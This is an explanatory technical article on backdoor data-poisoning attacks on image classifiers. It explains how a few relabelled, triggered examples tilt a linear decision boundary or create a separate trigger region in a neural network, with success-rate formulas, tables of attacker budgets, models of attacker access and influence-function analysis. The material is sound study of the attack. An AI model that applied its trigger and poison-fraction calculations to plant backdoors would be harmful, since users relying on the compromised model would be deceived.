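# Why backdoor attacks shift a model's decision boundary, and what access and knowledge the attacker needs

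## Backdoors, decision boundaries and the assumptions about the attacker

A backdoor is a hidden rule inside a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input carries a secret pattern. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds a few doctored examples to the training data. Those examples work by moving the model's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which its answer switches from one class to another. Accounts of the attack often include the assumption that the attacker owns the training data and knows the learning algorithm.

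### How training places the boundary

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph stored as a long list of pixel values, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Nobody writes the rule by hand. The builder picks a family of functions with adjustable numbers, the parameters, and collects examples whose correct labels are known. A loss function measures how far the classifier's output on one example lies from that example's label, and training searches for the parameters with the smallest total loss. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks, write this as

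$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)$$

where Θ stands for the parameters, F for the classifier, x for the S training inputs, z for their labels and 𝓛 for the loss. The sum has one term for each example, and nothing in it records where an example came from. Whoever adds an example adds a term, and the minimum may then lie somewhere else.

Two numbers per photograph are enough for a picture. Suppose a classifier has to separate stop signs from speed-limit signs, and receives only the redness of the sign, x₁, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the yellowness of its lower edge, x₂. Each photograph is then a point on graph paper. A linear classifier computes a score

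$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$$

and answers "stop" if the score is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. The points with a score of exactly zero form a straight line, and that line is the decision boundary. The two weights w₁ and w₂ set its slope; changing b slides it across the page.

The squared loss is (f(x) − y)², with y = +1 for a stop sign and y = −1 for a speed-limit sign. If every stop sign has redness 0.8 and every speed-limit sign 0.2, the score f(x) = (x₁ − 0.5)/0.3 is exactly +1 for stop signs and −1 for speed-limit signs, so the loss is zero. The boundary is the vertical line at redness 0.5. If it moves to 0.4, stop signs score 1.33 and speed-limit signs −0.67. The loss on each example is then about 0.11, so the boundary at 0.5 fits better. Yellowness varies slightly between photographs, in the same way for both kinds of sign, so any weight on it would only add error,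 and w₂ ends up at zero. Real signs also vary in redness, so the loss never quite reaches zero, but the fit works the same way.

With thousands of pixel values instead of two, the line becomes a flat surface in a space of thousands of dimensions. A neural network passes the input through many layers of simple nonlinear steps, so its boundary can curve or enclose separate regions. If there are more than two classes, the network gives each class a probability and picks the highest, so the boundary lies where the top two probabilities are equal. Training still minimises the same sum. Gu and colleagues point out that the exact minimum is hard to find for a deep network, and that practitioners use heuristic searches instead.

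### The stop sign with a sticker

The best-known demonstration in *BadNets* uses road signs. Gu and colleagues took 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed-limit and warning). They copied some of the stop-sign photographs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the bottom of each sign, changed the label to "speed limit", and trained a standard detector on the enlarged set. The backdoored detector got 89.3% of ordinary signs right on average, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered copies. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. With a bomb or flower sticker instead of the square, the rates were 94.2% and 93.7%. The team also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

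The sticker is the *trigger*, the pattern that activates the backdoor, and "speed limit" is the *target label*, the answer the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) models the trigger as the same step added to every input, turning x into x + αv, where v is a direction of length one and α is the strength. On the graph paper, v points straight up the yellowness axis. A real sticker covers pixels instead of adding to them, and Gu and colleagues scaled it to the size of each sign, so the step differs somewhat from one photograph to the next.

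A *poisoned example* is a training example that the attacker has added or altered, and the *poison fraction*, π, is the share of such examples in the training data. Papers count it in different ways:

- Gu and colleagues pick a share p of the training images and add doctored copies, which makes π equal to p/(1 + p). Copying every image gives a poison fraction of one half.
- Seddik and Seddik use the letter π for the poisoned share of one class only, the class whose members the attacker wants misread. With two classes of equal size, the share of the whole training set is half as large.
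- Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, write ρ and draw poisoned examples from all classes.

*BadNets* does not state what fraction of the road-sign training data was poisoned. In its experiments on handwritten digits, the smallest fraction was 10%. All of these poisoned examples had wrong labels, which makes the attack *dirty-label*. In a *clean-label* attack, the poisoned examples have labels that look correct to a human checker.

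Two rates measure the outcome. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test inputs that the model gets right. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) defines the second rate as

$$\Pr\left[F(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

where T is the operation that puts the trigger on the input and y is the true label. The condition on the right removes inputs that belong to the target class anyway: a speed-limit sign with a sticker that the detector reads as a speed-limit sign is no success for the attacker. The 90.3% in *BadNets* is narrower still, since it covers stop signs alone.

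An attack success rate means little without a baseline, which is how often an unpoisoned classifier gives triggered inputs the target label. The clean classifier on the graph paper gives yellowness no weight, so a yellow sticker moves a stop sign parallel to the boundary and the label stays "stop". For their two-class model, Seddik and Seddik prove that if the trigger direction carries no information about the class, an unpoisoned classifier gives triggered inputs the target label exactly as often as it misclassifies ordinary ones. A strong enough trigger that points towards the target class changes the label without any poisoning, and Seddik and Seddik do not count that as a backdoor.

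### Two goals at once

The attacker wants a high attack success rate and unchanged clean accuracy. Clean accuracy matters because Gu and colleagues assumed outsourced training, in which a user without enough computing power sends a description of the desired network to an outside trainer, who returns the trained parameters. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so the user accepts the model only if its accuracy on a validation set of held-out labelled examples reaches some threshold a\*. The malicious trainer never sees this set, but the backdoor goes undetected because none of the photographs in the set has the sticker. The trainer must also deliver the architecture that the user ordered and so cannot add a second network to detect stickers. The original network's weights must therefore both classify clean images correctly and respond to the sticker.

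Whether accuracy on clean inputs appears unchanged depends on what the user measures. In *BadNets*, average accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points with the yellow square, but accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0% to 93.3%. With the bomb sticker, speed-limit accuracy fell to 76.3%. A user who checked each class separately would have had some reason for suspicion. Wang and colleagues use a more demanding standard than a fixed threshold. They call an attack successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's expected error on both clean and triggered inputs stays within a constant factor of the unpoisoned model's error on clean inputs.

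### Neighbouring attacks

Other attacks that poison training data, or that fool a classifier with a sticker, differ from backdoors in their effect on the boundary. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), illustrates the difference with the same stop signs and speed-limit signs. *Indiscriminate* poisoning aims to lower overall accuracy by rotating the boundary until ordinary stop signs fall on the wrong side. Any validation test would expose the damage, so Cinà and colleagues consider this attack unworkable for an outsourced trainer. *Targeted* poisoning leaves the boundary nearly where it was, except around one chosen stop sign, which ends up on the speed-limit side. The attacker doesn't have to alter that sign when the model is in use.

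A backdoor affects more inputs than targeted poisoning because it works on any stop sign, including signs the attacker has never seen, but the attacker has to get the trigger onto the sign. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control over both training data and test inputs.

Adversarial examples target an honestly trained model, with no poisoning. In the notation above, the attacker searches for a direction v in which a small change carries an input across the existing boundary. The change can be a sticker on a stop sign, but the attacker has to search for a pattern that happens to fool the network. In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues stress that a backdoor attacker can choose the sticker freely, and all the stickers they tried worked. The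 backdoor attacker picks v first and then moves the boundary to suit it.

### Owning the data and knowing the algorithm

*Poisoning attacks* (Severi and Oprea, 2021), a set of lecture notes from a Northeastern University course, describes the attacker in *BadNets* as having almost complete knowledge: the entire training set, the architecture and the hyper-parameters (the settings of the training run). The attacker can also alter data points almost freely, add new ones and adjust the training until it converges. The notes call this "a very strong adversarial model". The assumption is reasonable for outsourced training, where the attacker is the trainer. Researchers were already granting attackers such knowledge before backdoors in neural networks appeared. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that researchers often assumed an adversary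 who knew at least the learning algorithm and the features, the measurements that the classifier takes as input.

"Owning the data" can mean any of three powers, and an attacker may have some without the others. An attacker with *read access* can see the training examples. One with *write access* can add or change some of them. One with *training control* can run the training, or alter its code, its settings or the finished weights. Anyone who downloads a public image collection can read it but cannot change the victim's copy. Someone who uploads a photograph to a website where the victim later gathers data has added an example without seeing the others. A cloud company that trains the model for a customer has all three powers.

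NIST's list of attacker capabilities has separate entries for control of training data, labels, model parameters, source code and test inputs, and for the ability to query the finished model. It defines control of training data as control of a subset. Cinà and colleagues separate outsourced training from two settings in which the user trains the model but collects data from untrusted sources. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can only corrupt data, excluding attacks that interfere with training or edit the weights directly. Chen and colleagues had already studied a weaker attacker with limited knowledge in 2017. Seddik and Seddik apply one model both to an insider who corrupts part of the data and to an outsourced trainer who hands over only the final weights.

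"Knowing the algorithm" also covers several kinds of knowledge. It can mean knowing the architecture (how many layers the network has and how they connect), the loss that training minimises, or settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the random starting weights. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) adds the trained parameters to the list. An attacker who works only through data can't know the poisoned model's parameters in advance, because they don't exist until the model has been trained on the poisoned data. Such an attacker could at most know an earlier version of the model, or a similar one.

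Attackers also differ in how much they know about the training data. An *omniscient attacker* knows every training example or the exact distribution the examples come from. An attacker who knows less collects similar data elsewhere and trains a *surrogate model* as a stand-in for the victim's.

Security researchers use three labels for how much an attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture and the settings. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to query the finished model. A *grey-box* attacker knows something in between, such as the architecture but not the training data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) treats the white-box case as a worst-case benchmark that is not always feasible. Researchers don't always agree on where one label ends and the next begins. *Wild Patterns*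 (2017) classifies an attacker who relies on a surrogate model as grey-box, while Cinà and colleagues classify the same attacker as black-box.

The labels also describe the attacker's knowledge without specifying the attacker's access. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) proposes a backdoor attack for all three levels of knowledge and gives its attacker the same access at each level.

| Attacker | Knowledge of the data | Knowledge of the model | Write access | Training control |
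|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, outsourced training | Full training set | Architecture and settings | Yes | Yes |
| *The Eminence in Shadow*, white-box | Data distribution | Full architecture | Yes, by adding examples | No |
| *The Eminence in Shadow*, grey-box | Domain and task | Approximate model family | Yes, by adding examples | No |
| *The Eminence in Shadow*, black-box | Public stand-ins and synthetic data | None directly | Yes, by adding examples | No |

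In its formal statement, *The Eminence in Shadow* gives the grey-box and black-box attackers the same conditions. Both have a model different from the victim's and data that follow the victim's distribution. The black-box attacker therefore starts with data that resemble the victim's, even though the verbal description gives this attacker no direct knowledge of the victim's data.

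## How poisoned examples tilt a linear boundary

The stop signs and speed-limit signs on the graph paper are enough to show how poisoned examples move a boundary. If each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points and training minimises the squared loss, the poisoned boundary has an exact formula. Seddik and Seddik derive this formula in the first of their two cases, where the model cannot learn new features.

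### Three clouds of points

Let x₁ be redness measured from the midpoint between the two classes, and x₂ be yellowness measured from its average. Both are in *noise units*, where one noise unit is the feature's standard deviation within a class. Stop signs then form a round cloud centred on (S, 0) and speed-limit signs form one centred on (−S, 0), where the *signal strength* S is half the distance between the two centres. The unpoisoned boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0. It correctly classifies a share Φ(S) of ordinary signs, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z. With S = 1.5, that share is 0.933.

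The attacker picks a fraction π of the stop signs, adds the trigger, which moves each of them up by α, and changes their labels to "speed limit". The training set now has three clouds:

| Cloud | Share of training data | Centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs (source class) | (1 − π)/2 | (S, 0) | +1 |
| Clean speed-limit signs (target class) | 1/2 | (−S, 0) | −1 |
| Poisoned stop signs | π/2 | (S, α) | −1 |

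Since π is a fraction of the stop signs only, π = 0.01 means that 0.5% of the whole training set is poisoned. The trigger is at right angles to the line between the class centres.

Real images have thousands of measurements, which vary by different amounts and often vary together. Seddik and Seddik deal with this by rescaling. Let the class means be ±μ, and let the covariance matrix Σ record how examples of one class vary around their mean. Then

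$$S = \sqrt{\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu}, \qquad T = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

T is the length, in noise units, of a trigger of strength one. A trigger of strength α therefore places the poisoned cloud a distance αT from the clean stop signs. After rescaling, the problem is the same as the graph-paper example, where T = 1, but with αT in place of α.

### The poisoned fit

Training again chooses the w₁, w₂ and b with the smallest average squared loss. At the minimum, the errors f(x) − y average to zero, and they also average to zero after multiplication by x₁ or by x₂. Otherwise a small change in b, w₁ or w₂ would lower the loss further. That gives three equations for three unknowns. The equation for the yellowness weight is

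$$w_2 + \frac{\pi}{2}\,\alpha\,(f_p + 1) = 0$$

where f_p is the score at the centre of the poisoned cloud, so f_p + 1 is the error there. The first term is the cost of putting weight on yellowness, which varies at random among ordinary signs. The second is the pull of the poisoned cloud. It is the product of the cloud's share of the data, its height on the page and its error.

The unpoisoned classifier has w₁ = S/(1 + S²) and w₂ = 0. For S = 1.5, it gives the centre of the poisoned cloud a score of 0.69, although the label there is now −1. The error is 1.69, or (1 + 2S²)/(1 + S²) in general. While the poison is still weak, this error has hardly changed, and the equation gives

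$$w_2 \approx -\frac{\pi\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{1+2S^2}{1+S^2}$$

which is −0.85πα in the example. The weight is negative, so yellowness now counts as evidence for "speed limit". On the page, the vertical boundary leans to the right, over the region above the stop signs.

After training, adding the sticker to a stop sign moves it up the page by α and changes its score by αw₂, which is proportional to πα². The trigger strength α is squared because it has an effect at two stages. A larger α gives the poisoned examples more influence over the boundary's slope during training, and it moves the input further up towards the tilted boundary at test time.

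The proportionality holds only while πα²T² is small. As the boundary tilts, it fits the poisoned cloud better, so the error f_p + 1 shrinks and the pull weakens. The exact weights that Seddik and Seddik give in their appendix imply a slope of

$$\frac{|w_2|}{w_1} = \frac{\pi\alpha\,(1+2S^2)}{S\,(2+\pi\alpha^2)}$$

for T = 1. At π = 0.01, the tilt is greatest when α is about 14, where it reaches 7.4 degrees, and it has fallen to 6.3 degrees by α = 25. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, find the same shape in a different setting, where the number of measurements is comparable to the number of examples and the fit includes a penalty on large weights. Their weight in the trigger direction has the form Aα/(B + Cα²), which rises to a peak and then falls.

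Whether the later fall hurts the attacker depends on the trigger's strength at test time. Flynn and colleagues hold that strength fixed, as it would be for a sticker of a set size, and vary only the strength used in training. Attack success then peaks and declines along with the tilt. They saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on photographs from two classes with 5% poison. Seddik and Seddik use the same strength in training and at test time, so the push on a triggered input keeps growing with α. A stronger trigger moves the input farther, which more than makes up for the smaller tilt.

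### The success rate and the price of a small poison fraction

For rare poison and a strong trigger, only one combination of the attacker's two quantities matters. Seddik and Seddik call it the trigger energy, e = πα²T². As π goes to zero with e held fixed, the attack success rate approaches

$$\text{ASR} = \Phi\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{e}{e+2}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is how far the average triggered sign lies on the "speed limit" side of the boundary. Stop signs start S = 1.5 noise units on the "stop" side, and the second term is how far the boundary has moved to the right at the height of the triggered signs. With no poison, e is zero and the rate is Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%, the ordinary error rate.

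However large e becomes, the boundary moves by at most (1 + 2S²)/S, which is 3.67 noise units in the example. The success rate therefore cannot exceed Φ((1 + S²)/S) = Φ(2.17), or about 0.985. This limit comes from the squared loss. With a very strong trigger, the centre of the poisoned cloud scores exactly −1, which is its label, and a lower score would add error. The scores of individual signs still vary around −1, with a standard deviation of S/(1 + S²) = 0.46, because redness varies. Zero is 2.17 standard deviations above −1, and the 1.5% of triggered signs that score above zero are still classified as "stop".

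Solving the success law for α gives the attacker's budget, the smallest trigger strength that reaches a chosen success rate a:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\frac{e_a}{\pi}}, \qquad e_a = \frac{2\kappa}{1-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{S\,(S+\Phi^{-1}(a))}{1+2S^2}$$

For a = 0.9 and S = 1.5, κ is 0.759 and e_a is 6.29. The trigger strength is then √(6.29/π), and the same calculation for other targets fills in the rest of this table:

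| π (share of stop signs) | α for 50% success | α for 90% | α for 98% | Tilt at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12 | 25 | 79 | 6.3° |
| 0.001 | 37 | 79 | 251 | 2.0° |
| 0.0001 | 118 | 251 | 793 | 0.6° |

Because α is proportional to π^(−1/2), an attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. The boundary in the bottom row tilts by only 0.6 degrees, but 251 noise units up the page this shifts it by 2.8 units, the same distance that a 6.3-degree tilt shifts it 25 units up. The last few points of success require a large increase in trigger strength, because 98% is close to the maximum. The limiting law is accurate even at π = 0.01, where the exact weights give a success rate of 90.0% with α = 25.07.

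Triggers this strong may not exist in practice. Suppose yellowness runs from 0 to 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.01. The whole scale then spans 100 noise units, so an attacker who has poisoned one stop sign in ten thousand cannot reach 90% with any sticker. A linear model is therefore hard to backdoor with very little poison, unless the attacker finds a direction with a larger T. For networks that learn features, the required strength α rises more slowly as the poisoned fraction π falls, with α ∝ π^(−1/4).

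Seddik and Seddik checked the linear law on classifiers fitted to 10,000 points, which they drew from bell-shaped clouds with the means and covariance of real image classes. At α = 5, raising π from 0.01 to 0.02 and then to 0.05 gave these success rates:

- handwritten 3s against 8s: 59%, 86% and 99%
- pullovers against coats: 25%, 64% and 97%
- ships against birds: 42%, 87% and 100%

Clean accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in each of the three classifiers. The third gets a third of ordinary images wrong, so it starts from a high baseline. When the team searched for the smallest α that reached a given success rate, the slope on logarithmic axes was close to −1/2, as predicted. The constants fit less well, since the digit classifier, with 85% clean accuracy, should have had a ceiling of about 98% but reached 99%.

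### Why clean accuracy survives

Poisoning changes two things about the boundary that ordinary signs could notice only in their accuracy: its position and its angle.

Relabelling some stop signs lowers the average label from 0 to −π, so b becomes about −π if the trigger is weak. This moves the boundary towards the stop signs by π(1 + S²)/S, which is 0.02 noise units at π = 0.01. Accuracy falls by 0.28 percentage points on stop signs and rises by the same amount on speed-limit signs, because the stop signs' margin shrinks by as much as the speed-limit signs' margin grows, and the two clouds are equally dense at the old boundary. Average accuracy doesn't change if the classes are the same size.

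The tilt has no first-order effect on accuracy either. Ordinary stop signs scatter evenly above and below the axis, and the tilted boundary is closer to those above but farther from those below, so the effects cancel to first order. A tilt of θ still reduces the separation slightly, from S to S cos θ. For small angles cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, and θ is proportional to π, so the loss is of order π².

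Both cancellations occur because the unpoisoned boundary is the most accurate one possible for these two clouds. Near that maximum, a small movement in any direction lowers accuracy by only a second-order amount. Seddik and Seddik prove that clean accuracy is Φ(S) plus terms of order π² for any trigger direction, and that the same holds for their nonlinear model. In the worked example with α = 25 and π = 0.01, the model mislabels nine in ten triggered stop signs, but clean accuracy falls only from 93.3% to 93.2%. The cancellation applies only to the average, so a user who tests each class separately could in principle see the first-order change, although detecting a difference of 0.3 points would require a large test set.

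If ordinary inputs don't vary in the trigger direction, even the second-order loss disappears. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a linear model poisoned along such a direction gives the same outputs on clean data as an unpoisoned one. For example, if every ordinary sign has the same yellowness, a tilt towards yellowness cannot change any ordinary sign's score.

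Flynn and colleagues add that a stronger training trigger can improve clean accuracy. A poisoned stop sign with a faint trigger is almost the same as an ordinary stop sign with the wrong label, and wrong labels shrink the weight on redness. A strong trigger moves the poisoned examples far enough from ordinary stop signs that the model can fit them separately. When there are about as many measurements as examples, the fitted weights also contain random error, so a larger weight on redness means better accuracy. The effect disappears when examples far outnumber measurements, the case Seddik and Seddik analyse.

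### Influence functions: the same argument for other models

The argument about pull and cost extends to any model that sits at the minimum of a smooth loss. Statisticians use *influence functions* to calculate how a fitted model responds to a small change in the weight of one data point. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method to modern machine learning. Let θ̂ be the trained parameters, and add an example z to the average loss with a small weight ε. The parameters then move at the rate

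$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss on z changes with each parameter. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, so it measures how sharply that loss curves upwards in each direction.

At the old minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The new example adds ε∇L to this gradient. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the old gradient by HΔ, so the total returns to zero when HΔ = −ε∇L.

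Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. If those points vary little in some direction, moving the parameters that way hardly raises their loss, so a given gradient moves the parameters further. Examples with a high loss also have more influence, and a relabelled stop sign starts with a high loss.

To first order, a group of poisoned examples moves the parameters by the sum of their individual influences, each divided by the number of training examples. In the graph-paper example, the gradient of the squared loss is proportional to the error times the input, which is 1.69α in the yellowness direction. The Hessian in that direction is the variance of yellowness, which is one, and the poisoned share of the data is π/2. Dividing the negative gradient by the Hessian and multiplying by the poisoned share gives −0.85πα, the tilt found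 earlier.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, applied this account to backdoors. They gradually raised the weight of the poisoned examples in the training loss from zero to one and recorded how the loss on triggered test images fell. The slope of that curve at zero is the sum of the influences of all poisoned examples on all triggered test images. In a linear classifier that separates handwritten 7s from 1s, with 10% of the training data altered, the classifier's weights grew in the bottom right corner of the image, where the trigger was. The loss on clean test images stayed almost constant as long as the classifier was flexible enough. Strongly regularised classifiers, which are trained with a large penalty on large weights, learned the backdoor slowly. In the formula, this penalty adds to the Hessian and so increases the resistance.

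### Where the first-order account fails

Influence functions describe an infinitesimal change, but a working backdoor usually makes a larger one. In the worked example with π = 0.01 and α = 25, the formula predicts a yellowness weight of −0.21, about four times the true weight of −0.051. The formula overestimates because it uses the model's error on the poisoned cloud before training on it, 1.69, and training reduces that error to 0.41.

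For least squares, an exact version exists. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, show that a set P of training examples changes the fit by

$$\hat\theta - \hat\theta_{-P} = \left(X_{-P}^\top X_{-P}\right)^{-1} X_P^\top r_P$$

where θ̂₋P is the fit without the set, X₋P holds the remaining inputs, X_P holds the inputs in the set, and r_P lists the errors (label minus score) that the set still has after training on everything. The equation for w₂ above is this formula on graph paper.

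Investigators face the reverse problem of estimating what a poisoned model would be like without certain examples. Here the first-order formula underestimates the change, because its Hessian still includes the suspicious examples, whose curvature makes the predicted change smaller. In the worked example, it would again be off by a factor of about four. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from logistic regression models for images, text and sound, and compared the predicted change with the result of retraining. The standard formula typically underestimated the effect, most of all when a model had about as many parameters as training examples. It also underestimated the effect of a single planted image of a car labeled "truck". Someone who screens a training set with influence functions may therefore overlook the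 most influential examples.

Adding up separate influences also ignores how examples in a group affect one another. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that influences add up only in the approximation, not in actual retraining. Poisoned examples with the same trigger interact strongly, since fitting one of them reduces the error on all the others. Summed influences can still be useful for ranking groups. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that the predicted and actual effects of large groups correlated well on real datasets, even when the predicted sizes were far off, but also showed that this correlation need not hold in general.

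The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction. Koh and Liang tested the formula without those conditions. For a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, the formula considerably overestimated the effect of removing examples until they smoothed the corner. For a small image network that had not finished training, they added artificial curvature, and the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

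The formula works less well for larger networks. Cinà and colleagues found the slope at zero too unstable to calculate for deep networks, so they estimated it by training with small finite weights. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note that neural networks usually violate the formula's assumptions, that the standard fixes change what it measures, and that the effect of removing one example is highly sensitive to randomness in retraining. In their tests on small language models, examples with high influence scores were relevant on average but did not always contain the property being studied. The formula can therefore suggest which way a few poisoned examples shift a network's boundary, but it is little help in predicting the boundary's final shape.

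### Poisoning that aims at accuracy

Indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to lower overall accuracy, has to move the boundary much further. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked linear support vector machines by adding 3% poisoned data. Test error rose from 3% to 24% on a spam filter and from 12% to 29% on a film review classifier, even though the defender first discarded examples that looked anomalous.

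In the two-cloud picture, a boundary with a 3% error rate would have to rotate by about 68 degrees, with no other change, to reach a 24% error rate. The backdoor in the worked example needs a rotation of only about 6 degrees. To make ordinary inputs fail, the boundary has to move through regions full of clean examples, which increases the loss. A backdoor tilts the boundary in a direction that has little effect on the loss from clean examples, and the trigger moves an input far enough in that direction to cross the boundary.

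Regularisation also has different effects in the two cases. Cinà and colleagues found that it made models learn backdoors more slowly. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang report that stronger regularisation can make a classifier easier to damage, because the model is less able to fit a small group of poisoned points separately from the rest of the data.

To choose effective points, an attacker who wants to lower accuracy has to work out which model the defender will end up with. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang therefore assume, as a deliberate worst case, that their attacker has the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The attacker in the three-cloud model adds the same step to any stop signs at hand and changes their labels, without calculating the boundary. The required length of the step depends on S and T, but an attacker who doesn't know these values can use a longer step,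 provided the trigger can be just as strong at test time.

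## How a neural network learns a separate region for the trigger

A linear classifier has a single flat boundary. Poisoned examples can slide or tilt it, but this also moves the boundary among ordinary inputs. A neural network can keep the boundary between ordinary stop signs and speed-limit signs almost where it was and put triggered inputs in a bulge in that boundary or on a separate island. The word "shift" fits an island less well than a tilted line, because an island adds new boundary in a part of the input space that previously had no training data.

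### A neuron that can bend its boundary

The second case that Seddik and Seddik solve adds one term to the linear classifier:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}\,(u^\top x)^2 + b$$

For an input x, uᵀx measures how far x lies along the *feature direction* u in the input space. The model squares that distance, and the curvature β sets how strongly the square affects the score. Seddik and Seddik point u along the trigger, after the same rescaling by noise as before. On the graph paper, u points along the yellowness axis, so the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + (β/2)x₂² + b. The boundary is a parabola, or a straight line if β is zero.

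On clean data β is exactly zero, because squared yellowness varies in the same way for both kinds of sign. With poison, the balance of pull and cost from the linear model sets the curvature. The poisoned cloud makes up π/2 of the data. With S = 1.5, the unpoisoned model's error on it is 1.69. The new feature, ½x₂², is on average α²/2 larger in the poisoned cloud than among ordinary signs. The cost of using the feature is its variance among ordinary signs, which is ½. While the poison is weak, this gives

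$$\beta \approx -\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot 1.69\cdot\frac{\alpha^2/2}{1/2} = -0.85\,\pi\alpha^2$$

For other values of S and T, the factor 0.85 becomes (1 + 2S²)/(2(1 + S²)), and αT replaces α.

After training, the squared term changes the score of a sign with a sticker of strength α by βα²/2, or −0.42πα⁴. The linear term changes it by −0.85πα², as in the linear model. The squared term has the larger effect once α exceeds about 1.4, and its effect grows much faster from there. Seddik and Seddik call the squared term a trigger detector because it has almost no effect on signs of ordinary yellowness and a large effect on signs with a sticker.

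For π = 0.01 and α = 7.7, their exact weights put the boundary at x₁ = 0.050x₂² + 0.017x₂ − 0.044. Nearly all ordinary signs lie within two noise units of average yellowness, and in that range the boundary moves by at most 0.2 units from its old position at x₁ = 0. At the height of the stickers, it moves 3.1 units to the right, well past the average stop sign at 1.5. Because the feature is a square, the boundary also bends to the right where x₂ is negative. The model would therefore misread a stop sign whose lower edge was 7.7 units *less* yellow than average, although the attacker never trained it to do so.

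The same change can be described as tilting a flat boundary. If we treat x₁, x₂ and ½x₂² as three separate measurements, the score is linear in them, so the boundary is a plane, and the poison tilts it towards the third axis. The last layer of an ordinary neural network classifier is also linear in the features that the earlier layers compute, so the classifier's boundary is flat in feature space even when it is curved in pixel space.

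### A weaker trigger is enough

For rare poison and a strong trigger, the success rate again depends on a single combination, which is now ϱ = πα⁴T⁴:

$$\text{ASR} = \Phi\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\varrho}{\varrho+4}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{4\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\,\pi}\right)^{1/4}$$

Here κ is the same function of S and the chosen success rate as in the linear model, and the maximum success rate is also the same, 0.985 for S = 1.5 and rare poison. Only the required trigger strength α differs. It is proportional to π^(−1/4), so an attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned examples needs a trigger about three times as strong, compared with ten times for a linear model.

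These are the strengths needed for 90% success with S = 1.5 and T = 1:

| π (share of stop signs) | Linear model | Quadratic neuron, limiting law | Quadratic neuron, exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.001 | 79 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| 0.0001 | 251 | 18.8 | 19.4 |

The limiting law overestimates the attacker's success at π = 0.01. With a strength of 6.0, the exact weights give a success rate of about 80%. At the height of the stickers, the score changes quickly with yellowness, so ordinary variation in yellowness scatters the scores of triggered signs, and the model still classifies some of them as "stop". The scatter shrinks as the poison becomes rarer and the trigger stronger.

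The bottom row changes an earlier conclusion. The linear model requires 251 noise units, more than any sticker can add on a yellowness scale that spans 100, but the quadratic neuron requires only about 19.

### Tests and limits of the quadratic neuron

Seddik and Seddik fitted the quadratic neuron to the same data as the linear model, with π between 0.01 and 0.36. On logarithmic axes, the smallest trigger that reached a given success rate followed the predicted slope of about −1/4, compared with −1/2 for the linear model. With synthetic data, π = 0.01 and α = 5, the neuron reached 70% success, close to the 68% that the exact weights give for S = 1.5 and T = 1. The linear model reached 33%, but its formula gives 14% for those values, so the quadratic neuron's advantage in that test was smaller than the theory predicts.

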